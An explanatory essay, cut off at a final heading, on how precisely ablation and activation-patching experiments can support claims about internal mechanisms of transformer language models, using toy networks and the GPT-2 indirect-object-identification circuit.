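# How precise can claims about neural network mechanisms be, given the tests available?

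## What does it mean for a test to be fine enough for a claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine and alter the numbers inside the network to find out. Developers design the training process, but training sets those numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure by which a language model completes a sentence or refuses a request, so researchers have to reverse-engineer it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into steps in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

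Mechanistic claims are statements about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. They can easily be more precise than the experiments behind them. Suppose a team disables one layer of a model and the model stops refusing harmful requests. The experiment supports the claim that disabling this layer stops refusals. It does not show that the layer is where the model detects harmful requests, because disabling a layer that only passed on the result of detection earlier in the network would have had the same effect. To decide whether a test is fine enough for a claim, we need to know what the parts of a network are, what researchers can do to them, and which rival claims would have predicted the same outcome.

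### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those so far. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates that vector layer by layer; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Much of the vocabulary for this process comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and the stream itself does no processing.

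Those components are attention heads and MLPs. An attention head moves information between positions in the text by weighting each token so far, collecting information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, and adding the result to the stream at the current token. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) passes each token's vector separately through a wide bank of simple units called neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step: x′ = x + Attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). Here x is the stream as it enters the layer, and Attention(x) is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads.

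After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Experimenters judge an intervention by an output measure called a readout, which is often the difference between two logits, such as those for the right name and a wrong one.

An activation is the value that a component takes on a particular input. It is usually a vector, or a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A direction is an arrow in that space, and the amount of a direction in an activation is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Several directions together span a subspace. Directions matter because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, which is why Sharkey and colleagues doubt that the architecture's own parts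 are the natural units of the computation. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better as units. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. If the output changes, it depended on that contribution.

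Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, usually between two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a city. If the output moves toward the source prompt's answer, the copied activation carried information relevant to the difference.

Steering adds a chosen vector, multiplied by a strength the researcher sets, to a model's activations. If increasing the strength makes the model refuse more often, for example, the researcher can use the vector to influence refusal.

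A single formula covers all of these. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the effect of an intervention as m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)). Here m is the readout, x is the input, z is the component, z₁ is the value the component takes on its own, and z₂ is the value the researcher forces on it, as marked by "do". Every term is a choice. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how language models handle code with conflicting cues, warns that patching results depend on the prompts, how the researcher corrupts or contrasts them, the size of the patched unit and the metric. A test therefore consists of all those choices, and two experiments that use the same method can differ in what they can distinguish.

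### Grain, resolution and equivalence classes

The grain of a claim is how finely it divides the possibilities. "One direction in layer 12 controls refusal" is finer than "layer 12 affects refusal", and a claim about all prompts is finer than a claim about the 200 prompts in an experiment. A test's resolution is the smallest difference between rival claims that it can detect.

To compare a claim with the available tests, we can group rival accounts of the mechanism by the results they predict. Accounts that predict the same result on every test form an equivalence class. The test results can identify a class but can't distinguish between the accounts in it. A claim is testable with these tests if, in every class, it is true of all the accounts or of none. If it is true of only some accounts in a class, results that identify that class leave the claim open. Noise makes the classes larger in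 practice, because the tests can't reliably distinguish accounts whose predictions differ by less than the measurement error.

This way of thinking comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies its terms to neural networks. The paper defines an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. For example, the estimand of an ablation experiment might be the average change in a logit difference, over a specified set of prompts, when a specified attention head outputs zero. The question "Is this the honesty feature?" has no estimand until someone specifies which quantity would answer it. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that cannot be told apart using the available interactions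 with the model. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and different values across classes. Measuring it then determines which class contains the true hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is true.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that identifiability depends on the network, the questions researchers ask about it, and the explanations they are willing to consider.

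### A worked example

Suppose a network has a single input x, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, a and b, each copy x, and the output y always equals x. Three researchers disagree about how the network computes y from a and b. One thinks it copies a, another thinks it copies b, and the third thinks it computes (a OR b), which is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1.

| Claim | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 after zeroing a | Output at x = 1 after zeroing b |
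|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y = b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = (a OR b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network's behaviour does not distinguish between the three claims. Recording a and b while the network runs does not help either, because the two are equal on every input. Zeroing a at x = 1 separates y = a from the other two claims, because only under y = a does the output drop to 0. Zeroing b in a separate run then distinguishes the remaining two. Neither ablation has any effect at x = 0, where both components are already zero, so resolution depends on the choice of input as much as on the choice of method.

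Suppose that a paper reports only the ablation of a, and that the output stayed at 1. If the paper concludes that y = b, that conclusion is too strong, since the OR rule predicts the same output. But the paper could safely say that b is enough to produce the output when a is gone. That statement is true of both surviving candidates and false of y = a, so one ablation is enough to establish it. A test that is too coarse to establish a claim can still refute it, as this ablation would have refuted y = b if the output had dropped.

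How a test sorts claims depends on which rivals are listed. Add y = (a AND b), which fits the behaviour equally well. Zeroing a now produces 0 under both y = a and y = (a AND b), so it no longer isolates y = a. The pair of ablations still separates all four claims, and there is no fifth. A rule that turns two binary values into one has four entries; the behaviour fixes the entries for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the ablations reveal the other two. A complete list of rivals is possible in toy examples but generally not in large networks, where the list contains only those the researchers happened to think of. Méloux and colleagues want papers to report the list so that readers can treat a short one as an assumption.

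Méloux and colleagues also use almost the same network to show that a common way of scoring explanations can miss differences between them. They take the OR rule as given and ask which components belong to the circuit, the part of the network that carries out the task. The usual check keeps the proposed circuit, sets everything outside it to zero and compares its outputs with the full network's. Component a alone, b alone and the pair all pass. But if a is forced to 1 while x is 0, the full network outputs 1, and a circuit made only of b fails to predict this. The matching test on b rules out the circuit made only of a. As long as at least one candidate fits every result exactly, adding tests can shrink an equivalence class or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

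### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Recording a and b failed because causal questions come in levels, and no amount of information from one level is enough to answer questions at a higher one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. The lowest is association. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a customer who buys toothpaste being more likely to buy floss, which can be established from sales records. The next level is intervention, such as what happens if the shop doubles the price. Past sales are not enough to predict this, because customers will react to the change. The highest is the counterfactual, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Even a controlled trial can't settle this, because nobody can rerun the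 same day for a patient without the drug they took.

Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal. If a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. This association does not establish that the model uses the information. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. A counterfactual question concerns one event. Given a prompt that got past the model's safeguards, which change in the activations would have made the model refuse?

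They argue that activation patching does not answer counterfactual questions, because these need a structural model that specifies what stays fixed while one thing changes. This seems too strict for claims about activations, because the network's own computation is the structural model. Pearl's obstacle is that a patient's day cannot be repeated, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, with the same weights and random seed, and change a single activation. The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept. To test "Had the model not taken this request for a joke, it would have refused," a researcher would have to change the activations in a way that removes only that interpretation, and usually nobody knows which change does that.

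Evidence from the right rung is also not enough by itself. In the worked example, y = b and the OR rule disagreed about the effects of interventions, and zeroing a was an intervention, yet the result fit both. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish the failure of using evidence from too low a rung from that of using evidence from the right rung that still fits more than one answer.

### Ways in which a claim can be too fine

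Such mismatches are common. About half of the published claims that Joshi and colleagues sampled can be read more strongly than their evidence supports. A claim can go beyond its evidence in several respects at once.

A test is most visibly too coarse for a claim when the claim names a more specific location than the one tested. For example, a researcher might patch the whole output of a layer, see the behaviour change, and attribute the change to one head or one direction inside the layer. The patch changed the whole output at once, so it can't show which part was responsible. The same problem occurs at smaller scales. If the evidence concerns a three-dimensional subspace, any three axes that span the subspace describe it equally well, so labelling an individual axis requires further evidence.

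A claim can identify the right component and still be too specific about what it represents. Suppose the honest answers in an experiment are also more formal than the dishonest ones. A direction that separates the two groups may then correspond to honesty or to formality, and further work on the same examples can't show which. To find out, researchers would need examples that are honest and casual, or dishonest and formal.

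A component's role, or the algorithm it takes part in, is another separate question. Elhage and colleagues note that what a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component removes it, so a patch to the stream at layer 12 also transfers what earlier layers have added. A successful patch therefore supports the claim that the stream at layer 12 carries the sentiment of the review and that the output depends on it, but not the finer claim that layer 12 computes the sentiment. Whether the model computes y = b or y = (a OR b) is likewise a question about its algorithm.

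Claims of uniqueness often come from the word "the". An experiment that changes a behaviour by altering a set of components has found a circuit, but calling it "the circuit" also claims that there is no other. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe the conditions under which patching can support such a claim. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and the readout must reflect the property that the claim is about. A good score on the readout does not show that these conditions hold.

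The last two excesses concern inputs. An effect on the tested prompts may disappear on prompts of another form, so a claim about a wider range of inputs needs evidence from that range or an argument for why the effect should carry over. A claim about a single case needs evidence from that case, because an average can hide individual effects. If an ablation raises a logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the logit difference changed on every prompt. Likewise, a large average effect does not establish that the component mattered for the particular harmful reply an investigator wants to explain.

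### Untested claims and untestable ones

A claim that goes beyond the experiments in one paper may still be easy to test. Suppose that the two ablations have settled on the OR rule, and that a and b can also take values between 0 and 1, as activations in real networks do. Several formulas agree with OR at 0 and 1: the larger of a and b, the sum a + b − ab, and a + b with a cap at 1. Forcing both components to 0.5 gives outputs of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 respectively. A paper that wrote "the network takes the maximum" on the strength of the ablations alone would be making an untested claim, and one more run would test it. (If the network never produces 0.5 in normal use, there is room to argue about how much that run reveals about its ordinary working.)

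Other claims could be tested in principle, but doing so would take too many experiments. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model on which researchers have tried many of these methods, has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets. Researchers can't ablate every set to show that only one produces a behaviour, nor can they run every possible prompt. They can narrow the search by assuming, for instance, that only small sets matter, but their conclusion then depends on that assumption.

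Researchers can easily mistake the limits of their instruments for limits on what can be tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet distinguishes them immediately. Calling a mechanistic claim untestable therefore requires an argument about all feasible experiments, including those the paper in question did not run.

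Sometimes that argument succeeds completely. "The larger of a and b" and "a, plus the amount by which b exceeds a, if it does" give the same output for every a and b. If the network stores the excess in a separate component, a researcher can test the second description by intervening on that component. If it does not, no experiment on the network can favour one description over the other, and they differ only in notation.

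## What does ablation show about a component?

In the network with two copying components, setting a to zero removed exactly what a carried, because a was always 0 or 1 and zero meant "off". In a language model, zero doesn't have that meaning. If a head adds roughly the same large vector to the residual stream on every input, later layers may rely on that vector, and zeroing the head removes it along with whatever the head adds about the current text. Researchers have therefore tried other replacement values, each of which removes something different.

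### What each replacement value deletes

We can write a component's activation on prompt x as a(x) = ā + v(x), where ā is the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts and v(x) is the difference from that average on prompt x. Zero ablation deletes both terms. Mean ablation sets the activation to ā, so it deletes only v(x). Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt x′, which is ā + v(x′), so it keeps the average but replaces v(x) with v(x′). Noise ablation adds random noise to the input token embeddings and uses the resulting activations. How much it deletes depends on the amount of noise, and like zero ablation, it can put the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

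Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, require only that the replacement convey no information about the current prompt. Zero, the mean or any other constant qualifies, as does a value from an independently drawn prompt. They propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting the value by gradient descent until the model's prediction error stops falling. This makes it harder to attribute the remaining damage to a poor choice of constant.

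In mean and resample ablation, the reference prompts affect what is tested as much as the formula does. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used mean ablation to study how GPT-2 Small does this. They averaged activations over sentences with three different names, template by template, so that each position kept its grammatical role. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, and the model needs that repetition to work out which name to predict. If they had averaged over IOI sentences, the mean would have preserved the repetition. A head that matters on their test therefore carries something that the average three-name sentence lacks.

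The replacement value can decide which connections belong to a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections contributes only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt, so resampling that connection changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the program. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on resampling, and none scored perfectly. Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead, made all three algorithms work on connections, and got perfect scores.

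Zero and mean ablation also disagree in trained models. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a search for the head behind one feature, a direction that an auxiliary network had extracted from the activations. Zeroing a certain head cut the feature by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The feature apparently depends on the head's constant output and not on anything the head adds about a particular prompt, so it would have been misleading to say that the head drives the feature.

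### The IOI circuit and its score

Wang and colleagues attribute IOI to a circuit of 26 heads that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) then steer attention away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Four other groups of heads support or counteract this process.

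To score the circuit, they ablated everything outside it and compared the logit difference between the two names with that of the full model. This is a measure of faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour:

faithfulness = 100 × E[F(x)correct − F(x)incorrect] / E[M(x)correct − M(x)incorrect]

M(x) is the full model's logits on prompt x, F(x) is the model's logits on x with everything outside the circuit ablated, and E is the average over prompts. The full model's average difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the score is 87%.

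### Six choices behind one number

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. They compared seven earlier studies, including this one, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | The test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
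| Value | Zero, noise, mean, another prompt's activation | Mean over three-name sentences |
| Token positions | All, or only those that the claim specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The last two choices determine what counts as success. If researchers ablate the circuit in a clean run, performance should collapse, but if they ablate everything else, it should survive. If they instead start from a corrupted prompt and restore clean activations, restoring the circuit should recover performance, and restoring everything else should not.

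In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues specified which heads read from which, so their circuit was a set of edges, but they tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating the heads outside a circuit leaves all connections between the heads inside it intact, even connections the circuit doesn't include. For example, Variengien, one of the study's authors, later noted in an online comment that the name movers could still read the correct output of the induction heads, another group that helps to detect the repetition, during the test. By then, a stricter test had given him a lower opinion of the explanation than the 87% figure had, though not low enough for him to strongly question the paper's claims.

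Ablating edges at the specified positions best represents the original hypothesis. When Miller and colleagues did this, the median score rose to well over 100%. The isolated circuit separated the two names more than the full model does, so the ablated edges must, on balance, have been reducing the difference. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Depending on the combination of these methods, the same circuit could score above 100% or below zero.

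The circuit's score also depended on smaller details of the test. It was higher for sentences that put the subject first than for those that put the indirect object first, and it rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. It was also much higher when a percentage was computed for each prompt and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by the other. A few prompts can dominate an average of percentages. For example, if the full model separates the names by only 0.01 and the circuit by 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. Even with the method fixed, scores varied so widely between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences.

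Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive to the ablation method. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model, and its edge-level score was much better with mean ablation than with resampling. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to chance, about 33%, but resampling reduced it to 0%, because every substitute activation came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit alone also scored 0% under resampling. This does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

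That work dates from 2024, and practice has changed somewhat since. When scoring a circuit, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the fully ablated model's score from both the numerator and the denominator, so a circuit that does no better than that model scores zero. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads by removing them and by patching in two directions, and reports dependence on the method as a result. Mean ablation remains common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on it but acknowledges that a stricter test would let an irrelevant node take any value it has on ordinary text.

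*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong follow-up to that paper, found that zero ablation usually produced much smaller circuits than mean ablation, though its author later suspected that the smaller circuits were less faithful. It also tested a nonsense task, in which the model should write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. An automated search found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy when all the others were ablated. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10. Searching for a subset of nodes that scores well can therefore create a mechanism that the intact model does not use.

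### Needed, but not only for this task

A drop in performance after ablation does not show that a component is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs, so by the usual standard these circuits are necessary. But ablating the circuit of a different task did almost as much harm, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. The gap in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

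Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A random control supports the claim that a task depends on these components more than on others like them. To call them the mechanism for addition, researchers also need to show that ablating them does less harm to other tasks.

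### When nothing happens

An ablation with no effect is even harder to interpret. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain why with a toy model in which a component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is the output of a later component. If f = −x, the later component cancels x, and y is always 0. If f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is zeroed, the later component acts as a backup, and y is always u. Zeroing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, just as it would if nothing used x.

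When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, had made up for the loss. They suspected that these backups arose because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the top token's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let the outputs of later layers change too. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt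 later layers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and some from late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the ambiguity can be complete. They construct a network in which a backup component and an irrelevant one have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one alone has no effect. The two differ only after the primary component is removed. In the terms of the previous section, "not needed" and "backed up" are in one equivalence class until researchers ablate components jointly.

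The IOI circuit comes close to this case. On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The number of possible joint ablations grows quickly with the number of components. With n components there are n single ablations, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. For the heads of GPT-2 Small, testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, but testing every set is not. Testing pairs is not always enough, because removing a component with two independent backups may have no effect until both backups are removed too. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues wanted the circuit and the full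 model to behave alike after the removal of any of these subsets, but could test only a sample. The two differed little when random subsets or whole groups of heads were removed, but a search for subsets that produced large differences found some where the gap was as high as 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference.

Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed by asking a narrower question. They start with a set of components already known to matter, ablate each remaining candidate with that set present and again with it removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 284 conditions, including the two baselines. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. The method finds backups for a primary set already identified,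 so it cannot show that an arbitrary head is irrelevant.

The term "backup" is disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components always push against the one under study, and that ablating it removes this opposition rather than causing a backup to take over. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by continuously varying the signal in a core component. The signal has its normal value at λ = 1, the value from a matched prompt with the opposite answer at λ = −1, and the midpoint of the two at λ = 0. They describe a later unit's contribution as E(λ) = own + γλ, where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core and a negative γ marks a counterweight. A backup that switched on would give a flat line followed by a rise, but the measured responses were close to straight lines. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope,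 and 52 of those slopes were negative.

An ordinary ablation gives only one data point besides the intact model's, and two points are not enough to tell whether the response to λ is linear or changes abruptly. The experimenter also doesn't choose the value of λ being tested, because zeroing a component produces a different λ on every prompt.

The evidence for a single explanation is still incomplete. Only seven of the ten IOI heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the law, all as counterweights. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs of five out of seven model families. This makes standing opposition plausible in general, but GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten heads are removed one after another in Pythia-410M,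 backup contributions grow and suppression fades. The components behind these two changes reacted differently when only their direct input from the removed heads was cut, so more than one mechanism may be involved. Under either explanation, a weak ablation effect is poor evidence that a component does nothing.

### Matching the ablation to the question

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit unless the ablation is also specified. A commenter on a LessWrong post about their study replied that a clearly stated question determines the right ablation. For example, zero ablation is right for finding out what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The researchers agreed, and their own advice is similar. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the machinery for determining that a name comes next, and mean ablation over sentences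 that all call for a name if the circuit should take this as given.

The reply works for most of the six choices. A claim about edges calls for edge ablation, and a claim about necessity calls for ablating the circuit itself. The choice between mean and resample ablation is harder, because both can remove the same information. The same reader regarded both as approximations to the average result over many substitute prompts that take less compute. Mean ablation can approximate it badly. If a later component squares an activation that is equally often −1 and 1, mean ablation makes that component output 0, but every resampled value makes it output 1. A single resample can also mislead, because it can push the model towards one particular wrong answer, as it did with the athletes. If the question is how the model performs on average without this prompt's information, the quantity to estimate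 is the average output over many resamples.

The ambiguity about backups remains whatever replacement value is used, because it depends on which other components are intact. The most precise claim that one ablation supports must therefore state its conditions. An example with invented numbers is "On IOI sentences from these 15 templates, replacing this head's output at the last token with its mean over three-name sentences lowers the average logit difference by 0.3, with all later components free to respond." If the logit difference does not change, the claim becomes "GPT-2 Small does not need this head for these sentences while its other heads are intact." A joint ablation can also show that a second head matters more once the first is gone. As with the layer whose removal stopped refusals, none of these results establishes what the head computes.

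## What does activation patching show about where information is carried?

A single activation can carry several kinds of information. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations may reflect the language of the sentence, the landmark, and the fact that a place name should follow. Ablating a component can spoil the completion by removing any of these, so it does not show which one mattered. Activation patching is more selective because the researcher chooses how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives three examples. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with its language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" finds components that determine which fact about the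 Colosseum the model recalls.

### Noising and denoising

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but one saved activation from the clean run replaces its own. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

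effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose components A and B feed a third component, which gives the right answer either when both inputs are correct (AND) or when at least one is (OR). Both inputs are correct in the clean run and wrong in the corrupted run.

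| Rule | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect, because B is still wrong | Breaks the behaviour |
| A OR B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still correct |

A null result therefore has more than one explanation. In the AND case, denoising A alone does not change the output, even though A carries half of what the answer requires. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives a common but overly strong interpretation, that if denoising does not change the output, the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. Noising has the opposite weakness and can miss the name movers in the IOI circuit, because their backups act like the other input to an OR.

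Patching can also identify one part of a circuit and miss others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize" because its clean activation already reflects what the head copied, so this result doesn't show that the head is also part of the circuit. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both word embeddings. Neither method finds components that behave the same way on both prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can't detect a component that only registers that the answer should be a country.

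### The corrupted prompt and the readout

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping a key word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's embedding. An influential earlier study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle MLPs. When Zhang and Nanda patched five adjacent MLPs at a time, the effect of patching again peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much weaker with word swaps.

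In IOI sentences, noise seemed to disrupt the model's mechanism as well as remove information. Name movers normally attend mostly to the correct name, but after noise they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise.

The results also depend on which word the researcher corrupts. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes the other name correct but keeps both names in the sentence, and patching detected at most one of the three name movers. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead revealed all three with almost every combination of methods. This makes sense if name movers carry the identity of the name, which only the latter corruption changes. These experiments all used denoising, so they do not show whether noising is equally sensitive to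 such choices.

A patch can have a large effect just by damaging the model's computation in general. In the corrupted run, the wrong answer has a much higher logit than the right one, so damage that narrows this gap will raise the logit difference towards its clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately to see whether the patch raised the right answer's logit or lowered the wrong one's.

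### From layers to directions

Researchers can patch a large target, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token position, or a smaller one, such as one attention head's output or a single neuron. The residual stream accumulates the output of earlier layers, so a strong effect from patching all of it shows only that the difference between the prompts has reached that position by that layer. Patching one attention head's output at the same position tests what that head adds.

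All these patches influence every later component that reads from the patched one. Path patching limits the change to one chosen connection. For example, component A might affect the output only through component B, or A might affect it directly while B reads from A and amplifies the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole components gives the same results in both cases. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only if A acts directly.

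A target can also be a subspace of an activation, such as one direction. Let a be the activation from the source prompt, b the activation from the prompt under test, and v a direction of length 1. Then

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where v·a is the amount of v in a. The patch replaces the amount of v in b with the amount in a and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to find a good one. Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. Its developers call such patches interchange interventions and use them to test proposed algorithms.

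### How a patch can create a pathway

A direction carries the difference between two prompts only if the activation's component along it differs between them and later computation responds to that component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that a search for such a direction can satisfy both conditions by combining two unrelated directions, one that meets each condition.

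Their toy network illustrates this. In a relabelled version, the input is x, the hidden values are h1 = x, h2 = x and h3 = 0, and the output is y = h1 + 2·h3. The network therefore copies x to y through h1. Changing h2 has no effect on y, so h2 is disconnected. Changing h3 would affect y, but h3 is 0 for every input, so it is dormant.

We can also run the network on x = −1 and patch in activations from x = +1 along the direction (h2 + h3)/√2. The component along this direction is 1/√2 in the source and −1/√2 in the target, a difference of √2. Multiplying this difference by the direction's entries, which are both 1/√2, shows that the patch adds 1 to both h2 and h3.

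| What is copied from x = +1 into x = −1 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| h1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| h2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| h3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The direction (h2 + h3)/√2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| h2 and h3 in full | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Patching along the combined direction has exactly the same effect on y as patching h1. The difference between the prompts comes from h2, and the patch transfers half of it to h3, where it affects the output. The last row of the table exposes the problem, since copying h2 and h3 in full has no effect even though the direction lies entirely within them. More prompt pairs would not expose it, because patching any x′ into any x along this direction gives y = x′.

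### The same pattern in GPT-2 Small

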